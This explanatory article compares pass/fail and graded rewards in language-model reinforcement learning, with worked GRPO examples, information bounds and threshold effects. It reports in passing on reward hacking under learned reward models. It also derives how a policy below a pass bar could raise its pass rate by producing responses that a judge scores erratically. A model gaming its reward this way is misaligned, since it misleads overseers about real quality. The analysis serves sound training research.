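# Pass/Fail and Graded Rewards in Language Model Training

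## How a score becomes pass or fail in training

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of on examples to copy. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a checker gives each one a score, called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scored responses more likely. A graded reward can take many values, such as a mark between 0 and 1 or the fraction of tests that a program passes. A binary reward takes two values, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

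Some rewards are binary because the checker can only report pass or fail, and others because the designer converts a more detailed score to pass or fail. The reward appears in the training code as a 1 or a 0 in both cases, but only the conversion discards information that the checker had provided.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model under training the *policy*, since for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over responses. A response sampled from it during training is a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one prompt form a *group*. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the Chinese company DeepSeek described the training of a reasoning model, R1-Zero, in enough detail to follow the loop:

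1. Sample. Each training step used 32 questions, and the policy wrote 16 responses to each.
2. Score. For a mathematics question, a rule extracted the final answer from a fixed place, such as a box, and compared it with the known answer. For a programming problem, the code ran against a set of tests. A program or model that checks a response and returns a verdict is a *verifier*.
3. Compare. Each response received an *advantage*, a number for how much better or worse it scored than the rest of its group.
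4. Update. The optimizer raised the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowered the probability of those with negative ones.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, and single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. To keep each update small, the training objective ignored gains from changing a response's probability too much at once, and a *KL penalty* penalized the policy for drifting from a reference model.

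The comparison in step 3 comes from group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). If a group of G responses has rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average. The price is more sampling: as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, GRPO runs often use far more responses per prompt than other methods, because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with its peers.

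Two features of the formula matter later. When the reward covers only the outcome, every token of a response gets the same advantage, so a solution with sound reasoning and a slip in the last line goes down as a whole. And since the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, the particular numbers for pass and fail drop out. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, projects typically give 1 for a correct answer and either 0 or −1 for an incorrect one. As long as correctness is the only reward, GRPO computes identical advantages from both. (Other algorithms treat the same verdicts differently, and with binary rewards many of them amount to climbing different surrogate objectives, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes.)

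### Eight responses to one prompt

Suppose a *judge*, a language model that grades responses, gives eight rollouts for one prompt the scores 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.72, 0.85 and 0.95. The designer can feed these scores to GRPO as they are, or first convert them to pass or fail using a *threshold*, the lowest score that counts as a pass. The raw scores have a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.25, which give the advantages in the second column.

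| Score | Advantage from the raw score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −1.67 | fail | fail |
| 0.30 | −1.07 | fail | fail |
| 0.45 | −0.48 | fail | fail |
| 0.55 | −0.08 | pass | fail |
| 0.60 | +0.11 | pass | fail |
| 0.72 | +0.59 | pass | fail |
| 0.85 | +1.10 | pass | pass |
| 0.95 | +1.50 | pass | pass |

With the bar at 0.5, five responses pass with an advantage of +0.77 each, and the three failures get −1.29 each. With the bar at 0.8, two responses pass with +1.73 each, and the six failures get −0.58 each. Training makes the response that scored 0.72 more likely under the raw scores and the lower bar, but less likely under the higher bar.

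The bar also determines how good the policy appears to be. The usual yardstick is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw n responses, with n at least k, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k responses, picked at random from the n, all fail. The result is then averaged over problems. A tempting shortcut is to plug the observed pass rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k, but Chen and colleagues showed that this is biased.

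At a threshold of 0.5, the eight responses above have a pass@1 of 62.5% and a pass@2 of 89%. At 0.8, the figures are 25% and 46%. (The shortcut would give 44% instead of 46%.) Pass@k can rise a lot as k grows. Codex, the code model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

### Four routes to a binary reward

**The verifier has only two verdicts.** A final answer matches the reference or it doesn't. The same goes for a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line: the proof goes through or it fails. Here the designer discards no finer score, because the checker never produced one. (Whether the verdict is right is a separate matter, since checkers pass some wrong responses and fail some right ones.)

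To get a graded reward on this route, someone has to design one. For vision tasks, a natural choice is the overlap between the region a model marks in an image and the correct region, divided by their combined area. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, lists this measure among its rule-based rewards. The options for text are less reliable. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared a binary and a graded rule on school mathematics questions whose reference answers ran to dozens of words. The binary rule checked whether the response contained the reference answer, and the graded rule measured how many words the two had in common. Training on the binary rule raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43.4% to 57.2%, while training on the graded rule lowered it slightly, to 41.7%. Extra levels help only if they track what the designer wants,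 and word overlap is a poor measure of correctness.

**Every check must pass.** Code is the most common example. Problems in HumanEval, the test set that Chen and colleagues released, have 7.7 unit tests on average, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. The graded counterpart is the *pass-rate reward*, the fraction of tests passed. A program that passes nine tests out of ten gets 0.9 under the pass-rate reward and 0 under pass/fail scoring. Unlike answer matching, running the tests already produces this more detailed information, and pass/fail scoring discards it.

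Researchers have differed for some time over whether that information is worth having. The paper that introduced APPS, a set of coding problems from 2021, reported both the share of problems fully solved, which it called strict accuracy, and the share of tests passed. According to Chen and colleagues, it included the share of tests passed only because so few solutions were fully correct that strict accuracy was noisy. They chose not to use the share of tests passed in their own work.

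Rubrics, the lists of criteria that judges apply to essays and reports, have the same structure as test suites, but designers often average the scores instead of requiring every criterion to pass. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents to write research reports. A judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the rubric reward is the average of these scores, weighted by importance. It makes up half of the total reward, and format, citations and use of search make up the rest. Requiring full marks on every criterion would be a poor way to start training, because a weak policy might never pass.

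**A threshold on a continuous score** is the case in the table. It arises whenever the score comes from a judge or a *reward model*, a model trained on human or AI preferences to score responses. Using the graded score instead requires no extra scoring, since the number already exists. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO this way, using a reward model's scores without a threshold.

The threshold can be hard to spot. When Su and colleagues checked their results, they considered asking a judge the same question several times and calling a response correct if at least half of the votes were favorable. The share of favorable votes is a graded score, with a threshold at one half. Even a judge told to output only 0 or 1 produces a finer score, which is the probability it assigns to the digit. In training, Su and colleagues sample their binary reward from that probability and use the probability itself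 as their graded reward.

In **rejection sampling**, the designer samples many responses, keeps the ones that pass, and trains the model to imitate them. The training code may contain no reward. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed that this method is close to reinforcement learning with a binary reward. In reinforcement learning, the update for each response is its reward times the direction that would make the response more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, wrong responses add nothing to the update, just as if they had been filtered out.

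At a threshold of 0.8, rejection sampling trains the model to imitate the two best of the eight responses, with equal weight, and ignores the other six. Given the same pass/fail labels, GRPO also makes the other six less likely. A graded version of rejection sampling would weight each response by its score. *DeepSeekMath* compared rejection sampling from the current policy with GRPO on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and GRPO did better on both benchmarks. The GRPO runs used a reward model's scores and also penalized bad responses, while rejection sampling did neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

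### Where the practice came from

Simplifying rewards is older than language models. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) presented DQN, an agent that learned video games from the pixels on the screen. Atari games keep score on very different scales, and the researchers wanted one learning rate to work for all seven games they tried. So during training they set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros alone. They acknowledged that this method, called reward clipping, kept the agent from telling a large reward from a small one of the same sign. A better-known 2015 paper on DQN applied reward clipping to many more games, and it became common practice.

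In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but clipping made it worth the same as eating a pellet. As van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, the agent was therefore learning to collect rewards often, whatever their size, which is a different goal from getting a high score. They replaced clipping with a method that rescales the learning targets during training, and the new agent learned to hunt ghosts.

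But the change didn't help in every game. In Time Pilot, the agent with true rewards learned to shoot the valuable mothership quickly and move to the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Over 57 games, the unclipped agent did at least as well on 32, with a median gain of just 0.4% and a mean gain of 34%. Clipping therefore made little difference on the typical game but lowered scores greatly on a few. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) gives a plausible reason why clipping often does little harm: many Atari games happen to suit a player who collects as many rewards as possible, regardless of size. This may not be true of other tasks.

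Pass/fail training of language models first took the form of filtering. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on commonsense questions, retrained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the process. The model reached 72.5% accuracy, against 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that had been trained to give answers directly. The filter's main weakness, which they also ran into, is that questions the model always gets wrong add nothing to the training data, so progress stops once no new questions become solvable. To get around this, they showed the model the right answer, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and trained on that reasoning as if the model had never had the hint.

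*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, gave the current approach its name, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. Its reward was 10 for a verifiably correct response and 0 otherwise, a value the team took from pilot runs and did not tune. The roughly 30,000 prompts covered grade-school word problems, competition mathematics and instructions that a program can check. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the word problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The team also tried adding a reward model's scores to the pass/fail rewards, but advised against it because it did worse on the word problems and gave noisier results overall.

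The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) similarly favored rules wherever they could validate an answer, on the grounds that rules resist manipulation. A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* gave two reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. Such reward models are prone to *reward hacking* in large-scale training, meaning that the model being trained raises its score without doing the task better. Retraining the reward models also takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline.

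Both are reasons to prefer rules over learned models, but not to prefer two values over many, since a rule can return a fraction and a learned judge can return a yes or no. DeepSeek's rewards weren't purely binary. R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. The later R1 model also got a graded bonus based on the share of words in the target language. DeepSeek used reward models for general requests such as writing, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage, because longer exposure led to reward hacking.

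### How common binary rewards are in 2026

Binary rewards are the default for tasks with a checkable answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, states that RLVR underpins most open reasoning models and defines its reward as 0 or 1 without further comment. *DéjàQ* (2026), which generates training problems, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) use the same definition. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) states that the reward typically depends on whether the final answer is correct, but that more structured rewards are possible where parts of the reasoning can be checked. These papers show what researchers treat as standard, but they don't count how many training runs use binary rewards.

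A verifiable reward can be graded instead of binary. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) includes the F1 score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, among the programs that can supply an RLVR reward, along with unit tests and exact matching. Graded rewards are much more common outside mathematics and code. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that standard RLVR fails for most real-world tasks because no program can check whether the response is correct, and describes a growing body of work that trains on rubric scores instead. Even where a program can check the answer, it is unsettled when binary rewards are enough and when training needs richer supervision, which *High-Dimensional Statistics* lists as an open question.

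## Working out what information the cut discards

Whether a binary reward is enough depends partly on how much detail the conversion to pass or fail discards. A designer can estimate this loss before training from a batch of scored responses, either by measuring it in bits or by checking how closely the verdicts follow the scores. A simple identity about averages also shows which improvements a binary reward misses entirely.

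### Bits per verdict

Information theory measures a message by how hard it was to predict. If a response passes with probability p, its verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, a quantity called entropy. A policy that passes half the time gets 1 bit per verdict, the most that two outcomes allow. At a pass rate of 1% it gets 0.08 bits, because 99 verdicts out of 100 are the failures anyone would have bet on. In a group of eight, according to *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), each verdict is worth 1 bit when four responses pass, 0.81 bits when two or six pass, and 0.54 bits when one or seven pass.

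The eight scores from the previous section, which ran from 0.15 to 0.95, are all different, so picking one response at random and reporting its score conveys log₂(8) = 3 bits. Reporting only whether it passed conveys 0.95 bits with the bar at 0.5 and 0.81 bits with the bar at 0.8. By this count, the cut discards about 70% of the information.

*sft v rl* (2025), a blog post, proves that a pass/fail verdict gives a training update at most one bit of information about the right answer in a toy task where each prompt has one right answer. This limit holds even though the verdict multiplies a gradient with an entry for every weight in the model. The policy wrote its response without access to the answer, so any information about the answer in the update must have come from the verdict. The proof extends to graded rewards, where a reward rounded to b bits can convey up to b bits.

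Sampling more responses per prompt is of limited help. In the toy task, if a group contains M different final answers, its verdicts together provide at most log₂(M + 1) bits of information about the correct answer. For eight responses, this limit is about 3.2 bits if all the answers differ and 1 bit if they are all the same.

The discarded information includes why a response failed. *STRIDE* (2026) points out that responses with completely different logical errors can get the same reward. The update is then made without any information about where each response went wrong.

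### Few bits, fast learning

In late 2025 several writers drew conclusions from this bound, some of them pessimistic. Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) of a text. Ord estimated that each token provides about 3 bits even late in pretraining. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a pass/fail reward, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For the longest agent tasks, the figure is below one bit per million tokens.

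Dwarkesh Patel's *bits per sample* (2025) added that a pass/fail verdict gives a weak policy much less than one bit on average. A model that is shown the right answer gains −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability it had given that answer. At 1% this is 6.6 bits, against an average of 0.08 bits for a verdict on the model's own attempt. Patel also argued that if each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing, a policy that starts from a tiny pass rate spends nearly all of its training at pass rates where verdicts provide almost no information.

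Reinforcement learning works even though pass/fail verdicts carry little information. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), researchers at the American AI company Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each, so the verdicts could convey at most 320,000 bits. They reasoned that a small adapter, a set of added weights trained while the original ones stay frozen, should have room for all of that information. An adapter with 3 million parameters did learn as well as the full model. By the same count, the verdicts in R1-Zero's whole training run supplied at most 5.3 million bits, yet the model's AIME accuracy rose about fivefold.

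*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose writer once accepted Ord's reasoning, argues that the bit count is right but that some bits are more useful than others. Most of what a model learns in pretraining concerns the wording of texts that have little to do with the task, whereas a verdict is entirely about the task. A strong pretrained model also needs few bits to go from occasional to reliable success, which is why gains can show up within ten training steps. Verdicts supply far too few bits to teach a model English.

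Ord and Patel had conceded part of this. Both noted that information about success is worth more than the exact wording of a web page, and Ord stressed that the bound is an upper limit that actual learning may not reach.

A model can sometimes improve even when its rewards carry no information about correctness. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rewards assigned by coin toss. In the best of 16 runs, its accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems rose from 13.5% to 80%. The mean gain was only 4.5 percentage points, so this is not a reliable way to train a model. But the best run's improvement can't have come from information in the reward. More likely, the model had a latent ability that some of the random updates happened to bring out.

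The entropy bound therefore limits how much a policy can learn about which responses are right, but it doesn't determine how much the policy can improve. It is also a weak argument for graded rewards, because a ten-level score would raise the maximum for a 10,000-token response from 1 bit to 3.3 bits, which hardly changes the comparison with pretraining. Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits even from a 32-bit reward.

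### How closely the verdicts follow the scores

Entropy also doesn't reflect the size of differences, so confusing a 0.15 with a 0.16 counts as the same loss as confusing it with a 0.45. Correlation takes size into account, and psychologists worked out decades ago how a cut affects it.

Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, criticized researchers who split continuous measures, such as attitude scales, into high and low. Suppose a score has correlation r with something else of interest, here the true quality of a response, and that the two are jointly normal (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve). After the cut, the correlation shrinks to e × r, where

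e = φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

Here z is the cut point in standard deviations from the mean, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point, and p is the share of cases that pass. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the cut reduces it to e² times its original value.

| Pass rate | Entropy of the verdict (bits) | Correlation kept (e) | Variance explained that survives (e²) |
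|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.73 | 54% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.58 | 34% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.47 | 22% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.27 | 7% |

The table is symmetric, so a cut with a 95% pass rate discards as much information as one with a 5% pass rate. A cut at the median discards the least, but it still loses over a third of the variance explained.

Cohen expressed the loss in sample sizes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, a researcher needs 84 cases with the original scores and 133 after a median split, an increase of 58%. If the cut is one standard deviation from the mean, the increase is about 130%.

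Roughly the same arithmetic applies to GRPO. Its advantages are standardized rewards, so over a large group the average push toward any feature of the responses is proportional to the correlation between that feature and the reward. A median cut weakens the push to 80% of its former strength and leaves the sampling noise about the same. Making up for that takes 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as many rollouts, which matches Cohen's 58%. At a 5% pass rate it takes about 4.5 times as many. (This assumes normal distributions and weak correlations.)

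Real scores aren't normally distributed. Cohen guessed that e would be up to 15% higher in real data, and the eight example scores fit that guess. With the bar at 0.5, their verdicts correlate with the scores at 0.83 and account for 69% of the variance, while the formula predicts 61% for the same pass rate. With the bar at 0.8, the verdicts account for 56%, and the formula predicts 54%.

The loss comes on top of any noise in the scores. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with quality, a median cut lowers the correlation to about 0.48. Crude scores therefore don't justify the cut, since under these assumptions it makes them cruder.

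### One threshold out of many

A response with a score of 0.72 passes at every threshold below 0.72 and fails at the rest. So if someone drew the threshold at random between 0 and 1, the response would pass with probability 0.72. Averaging over all of a policy's responses gives an identity for any reward r between 0 and 1:

E[r] = ∫₀¹ P(r > τ) dτ

In words, the expected reward equals the probability of exceeding a threshold τ, averaged over all thresholds. For the eight scores the calculation looks like this:

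| Thresholds | Share of responses above | Width of the range | Share × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 8/8 | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 7/8 | 0.15 | 0.131 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 6/8 | 0.15 | 0.113 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 5/8 | 0.10 | 0.063 |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 4/8 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.60 to 0.72 | 3/8 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| 0.72 to 0.85 | 2/8 | 0.13 | 0.033 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 1/8 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| 0.95 to 1 | 0/8 | 0.05 | 0 |

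The last column adds up to the mean score, 0.571, apart from rounding. Training on the graded reward raises this total, and every row except the last contributes to it. Training with the bar at 0.5 raises only the fraction in the fourth row, 5/8, and training with the bar at 0.8 raises only the fraction in the seventh, 2/8.

A binary reward changes only when a response crosses the threshold. Suppose training raises one response's score from 0.55 to 0.75. The mean score goes up by 0.025, but neither pass rate changes. If training instead raises another response's score from 0.45 to 0.55, the mean goes up by half as much, but the pass rate at 0.5 rises from 62.5% to 75%.

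Averaging has a weakness of its own, since two policies can have the same mean score and very different chances of an outstanding response. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called TailRL. It still uses every threshold, but it averages the logarithm of the probability of exceeding each one:

J = ∫₀¹ log P(r > τ) dτ

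The logarithm gives more weight to thresholds that the policy rarely exceeds. In practice, TailRL splits one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the responses in the group that exceed it. Each response's weight is its total credit minus the group's average. In the example, only the response at 0.95 exceeds the thresholds between 0.85 and 0.95, so it gets all the credit for them. Its weight is 2.2 times that of the response at 0.85, whereas its advantage under GRPO is 1.4 times as large.

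This can make a large difference even when every method has the full graded reward. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to speed up C++ programs. A wrong program earned 0, and a correct one earned its speedup over the original. Before training, only 2.1% of the responses were both correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, learned to copy the input program, which earns a safe reward of 1. The model trained with TailRL kept sampling risky rewrites and reached a mean reward of 2.92. GRPO and RLOO are designed to maximize the mean reward, but they fell short because their models stopped sampling the rare responses that would have raised it.

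### A test on bounding boxes

Ramasubramanian and colleagues also measured directly what a cut loses. They trained an image network, not a language model, to draw a box around the object in a photograph. The network chose the box's center, width and height from 50 possible values each. The reward was the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes, measured as in the previous section.

The researchers trained one version of the network on the full overlap score with TailRL. They trained two others on binary rewards, with a pass threshold of 0.5 or 0.75 overlap, using MaxRL, which maximizes the logarithm of the pass probability. They tried 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 rollouts per image, keeping all other settings the same, and measured how often each version's preferred box exceeded each of three overlap thresholds on new images.

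| Training reward | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail at 0.5 (MaxRL) | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Pass/fail at 0.75 (MaxRL) | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Full overlap score (TailRL) | 78% | 63% | 39% |

Networks trained on a binary reward did as well as those trained on the full score at overlaps up to the reward's threshold, and worse above it. The network trained with a threshold of 0.5 almost never drew a box with an overlap above 0.9. A designer who tested only at 0.5 would have concluded that the cut did not hurt performance. All figures are approximate.

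More rollouts did not close the gap. At the stricter tests, TailRL kept improving as the number of rollouts grew, while the binary versions leveled off. Extra cases make up for the cut in Cohen's arithmetic because, under Cohen's assumptions, a feature that makes a pass more likely also raises the score in general. The verdicts are then a noisier guide to the same goal, and more data reduces the noise. With the boxes, raising the pass rate and raising the overlap can become different goals. Once nearly every sampled box for a photograph has an overlap above 0.5, nearly every verdict is a pass, and H(p) is close to zero. A box at 0.55 and a box at 0.95 both earn a 1, so a thousand such verdicts give a very precise estimate of the pass rate but no information about which box is better.

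The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, because the versions also differ in algorithm. But the algorithms differ less than their names suggest. With a binary reward, every threshold between 0 and 1 separates the same passes from the same failures, and TailRL's formula becomes exactly MaxRL's. In effect, the experiment applied one rule to three rewards. It does not show how much the cut would hurt performance under GRPO. An algorithm may also fail to make good use of the finer score. GRPO and RLOO trained on the full overlap score with 1,024 rollouts did worse than TailRL with 16, even at the 0.5 test.

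*T2I-Eval-R1* (2025) used GRPO to train a model to evaluate computer-generated images, first with a continuous reward and then with a binary one for correct answers. The binary reward did worse on every benchmark. The gap was larger when the model rated single images on a continuous scale than when it compared two images and had only three possible answers. This is consistent with the idea that a binary reward hurts performance more when there is more detail to discard.

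### When the lost detail matters

These calculations measure how much of the score the cut removes. Training loses something only if the removed part is related to quality. In the box experiment, it was guaranteed to be, because the same overlap score was used as both the reward and the test.

Counting bits is the least reliable way to measure what information the cut discards. If a judge added a random digit to each score, entropy would rise by 3.3 bits per score, but the scores would be no more informative about quality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning from human comparisons, shows that binary labels can also have high entropy while containing almost no information about what people would prefer on reflection.

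Cohen acknowledged that his formula also has an exception. If quality jumps at some point and is flat on either side, cutting the score there can raise its correlation with quality. He thought such cases were rare in psychology, but they may be more common among rewards. In *Discriminative Perception via Anchored Description for Reasoning Segmentation* (2026), for example, a binary reward beat two continuous ones, apparently because the continuous scores were noisy.

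To check whether the cut discards useful information, a designer can take pairs of responses that fall on the same side of it, have people judge which response in each pair is better, and count how often the finer score agrees. If it agrees about half the time, as expected by chance, the cut discards nothing of value.

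## Setting the threshold

Moving the threshold can change whether training makes a response more or less likely. In the running example of eight scored rollouts, GRPO gives the rollout that scored 0.55 an advantage of +0.77 when the threshold is 0.5, and −0.58 when it is 0.8.

The threshold also changes the size of the updates, because it affects the fraction p of the group that passes. GRPO's formula gives every pass an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and every failure an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)).

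| Threshold | Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Response at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 0.5 | 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| 0.58 | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.8 | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.9 | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

The response that scored 0.55 does best when the threshold is just below its score and worst when the threshold is just above it. A low threshold concentrates training on the worst responses, and a high one concentrates it on the best. At 0.2, the largest update in the group pushes down the one bad response, and at 0.9, the largest update pushes up the one excellent response.

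### How the bar changes the value of risk

Suppose a policy can approach a task in two ways. The safe way always scores 0.6. The risky way scores 0.3 half the time and 0.9 the other half, so it also averages 0.6. A graded reward therefore favors neither. The risky way passes half the time whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.8, but the safe way always passes at 0.5 and never passes at 0.8, so a pass/fail reward favors the safe way at the lower threshold and the risky way at the higher one.

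The same holds for continuous scores. Assume that a policy's scores on a prompt follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ, and that a response passes if it scores at least τ. Then

P(pass) = P(Z ≥ (τ − μ)/σ) = Φ((μ − τ)/σ)

where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ(x) is the probability that it falls below x. Write z for (μ − τ)/σ and φ(z) for the height of the standard curve at z. The slopes of the pass probability are

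∂P/∂μ = φ(z)/σ and ∂P/∂σ = −z φ(z)/σ

A higher mean score always raises the pass rate. A wider spread brings the mean closer to the threshold, measured in standard deviations, which raises the pass rate when the mean is below the threshold and lowers it when the mean is above. Suppose scores are normally distributed and the threshold is 0.7. Doubling the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the pass rate from 2% to 16% for a policy with a mean of 0.5, but lowers it from 84% to 69% for a policy with a mean of 0.8.

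This table gives the slopes for a bar of 0.7 and a spread of 0.1, in percentage points of pass rate per 0.01.

| Mean score | Pass rate | Slope for a higher mean | Slope for a wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| 0.6 | 16% | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| 0.7 | 50% | +4.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 84% | +2.4 | −2.4 |
| 0.9 | 98% | +0.5 | −1.1 |

In the first row, a small increase in spread raises the pass rate twice as much as an equal increase in mean quality. A policy that far below the threshold therefore gains more from becoming erratic than from becoming better. Once its mean passes the threshold, becoming more consistent raises its pass rate.

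A small improvement in a prompt's mean score raises the pass rate most when the mean is near the threshold, about seven times as much as when it is two standard deviations away. GRPO reduces this ratio to about two in large groups because it divides by the standard deviation of the pass/fail rewards, which is small when passes are either rare or nearly universal.

The spread in scores includes any noise from the judge. If quality has a spread of 0.1 and the judge adds independent errors with a spread of 0.17, the scores have a spread of 0.2. The policy in the first row would pass 16% of the time instead of 2%, with no improvement in quality. A policy whose average score is below the bar can therefore raise its pass rate by writing responses that the judge scores erratically.

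Under a graded reward, changing the spread σ without changing the mean μ leaves the average reward the same. But responses can still become less varied during training. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths through text mazes, with partial credit for ending closer to the goal. The policy's entropy fell within the first few hundred steps under both GRPO and RLOO.

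The spread incentive is derived from arithmetic rather than from observations of language models. The arithmetic shows which changes would raise the pass rate, but training may not produce them. The bounding-box experiment doesn't show whether language model training would, because it used an image network and counted how many boxes cleared each threshold without measuring how much the scores varied. Most of the evidence from language models concerns a simpler problem, whether the policy passes often enough to learn anything.

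### Comparing thresholds on a fixed test

In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to work out a user's taste in films. For up to ten turns, the model asks which of two films the user prefers. It then submits a list of weights for the films' attributes. It earns a reward of 1 if the cosine similarity between its weights and the user's true weights exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two lists have the same proportions. The researchers tried four thresholds, each with plain PPO and with their own method, which ends an episode early when the model stops making progress.

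| Threshold | Plain PPO | PPO with shortened episodes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55.3% | 63.0% | +7.7 |
| 0.88 | 42.0% | 49.0% | +7.0 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 37.7% | +4.0 |
| 0.95 | 4.3% | 3.7% | −0.7 |

The sweep gives no reason to prefer a threshold of 0.85 to 0.90, although 0.85 looks best by far. The percentages are the share of answers above the threshold, and the test threshold appears to have changed with the reward threshold. If so, an equally good policy would score lower at a higher threshold. A single bell curve with a mean of 0.86 and a spread of 0.09 reproduces the first three plain PPO figures almost exactly, so those three runs could have produced equally good policies.

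The run at 0.95 had a pass rate of 4%, well below the 16% that the same bell curve predicts. Part of the gap may come from the curve itself, which extends past 1 even though cosine similarity can't. Zou and colleagues instead suggest that passes were too rare for PPO to learn from. The last column of the table fits their explanation, and it is sound evidence because both figures in each row come from the same test. Shortening the episodes helped at the three lower thresholds but made no real difference at 0.95, where the two runs differ by two answers out of 300.

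A fair comparison of thresholds scores every run on the same test, as Ramasubramanian and colleagues did with bounding boxes. The stricter threshold scored higher with no visible drawback, presumably because the network still met it often enough to learn.

*R3S* (2026) also used one test throughout, and found that a middle threshold worked best. Its threshold decides which problems enter training rather than which responses pass. The method trains a model on translations of English problems. If the model can't solve a problem even in English, a reward of zero is weak evidence about the translation, so *R3S* keeps only problems that the model solves in English often enough. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the evaluation score was 44.1% with no filter, 46.6% with a minimum solve rate of 1/6, 47.4% at 1/3 and 45.3% at 1/2. The strictest filter made the rewards more reliable but left too few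 problems to train on.

### How wide to make a tolerance

When the correct answer is a number or a position, the threshold is a tolerance. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, taught a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to mark points and draw lines on charts. One version of the reward gave full credit to marks within 10 pixels of the right place and nothing to the rest. The other version fell in a straight line with distance d:

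score = max(0, 1 − d/T)

For a point, T was a quarter of the image's diagonal, or 181 pixels on a square chart 512 pixels wide.

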